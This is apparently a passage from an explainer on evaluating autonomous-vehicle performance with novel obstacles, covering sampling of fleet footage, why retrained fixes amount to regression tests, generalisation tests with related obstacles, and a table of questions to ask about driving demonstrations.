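A fleet operator could count encounters from its sensor logs, but a search for animals that the car detected would leave out those it missed. The operator should search the stored footage with a separate, slower detector and have people inspect a random sample, as in the audit of training data. It should also count animals that the car passed safely, and record the distance, light and speed for each encounter.

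### A fix makes the obstacle familiar

If Waymo trained its corrected software on chains, chains are no longer an unseen class, and a car that later stops at one shows only that the correction worked. The same applies to grey cats if Tesla adds them to its data.

Changing a rule can have a similar effect without new training, as in Uber's rerun of its 2018 crash. A system that succeeds on a known failure has passed a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned.

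Avride's first response, by contrast, was to temporarily keep its cars away from the roads around the lake, according to Landymore. This should reduce the number of ducks they meet, but it does not change how a car responds to a duck. Even if Avride's cars hit no more ducks during the restriction, the model may be just as likely as before to hit one it meets.

A tester can check whether a fix generalises by using a related obstacle that the engineers did not collect data on. If the fix was for chains and gates, the tester might use a rope across a driveway or a half-lowered boom. The tester should choose the obstacle after the developer has frozen the software, and include an open gate to check that the fix has not just made the car less likely to enter any driveway.

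### Questions to ask about a demonstration

These questions apply to successes and failures alike. For a road incident, "attempts" means all the encounters with that kind of obstacle.

| Question | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| What exactly was new? | The obstacle's class, appearance, size or movement, or else the city, road or vehicle |
| How does the developer know it was new? | The datasets searched, including pretraining and simulated data, and the method used |
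| How many attempts were there? | Every run or encounter, including rehearsals and runs that the developer stopped early |
| Who chose the clip, and when? | A rule fixed before filming, or all the footage |
| Who set up the test and paid for it? | The names of the organisers, sponsors and suppliers of equipment |
| Which system was driving? | The product name, software version, computer and sensors |
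| Had the team prepared for this place? | Any maps, practice runs or local training data |
| What did the human do? | Pedal and steering records, and the rule for taking over |
| Which layer stopped the car? | A log of commands from the driving model and the emergency brake |
| Could a competent driver have avoided the obstacle? | The speed, and the distance at which the obstacle became visible |
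| What happened with a familiar obstacle? | Matched runs at the same place, speed and level of light |
| What happened when no response was needed? | Runs with an empty road and with the obstacle safely to one side |
| Could darkness, size or thinness explain a failure? | Runs that change one of these at a time |
| Has the developer changed anything since? | The date of the change, the data added, and results with a related obstacle |
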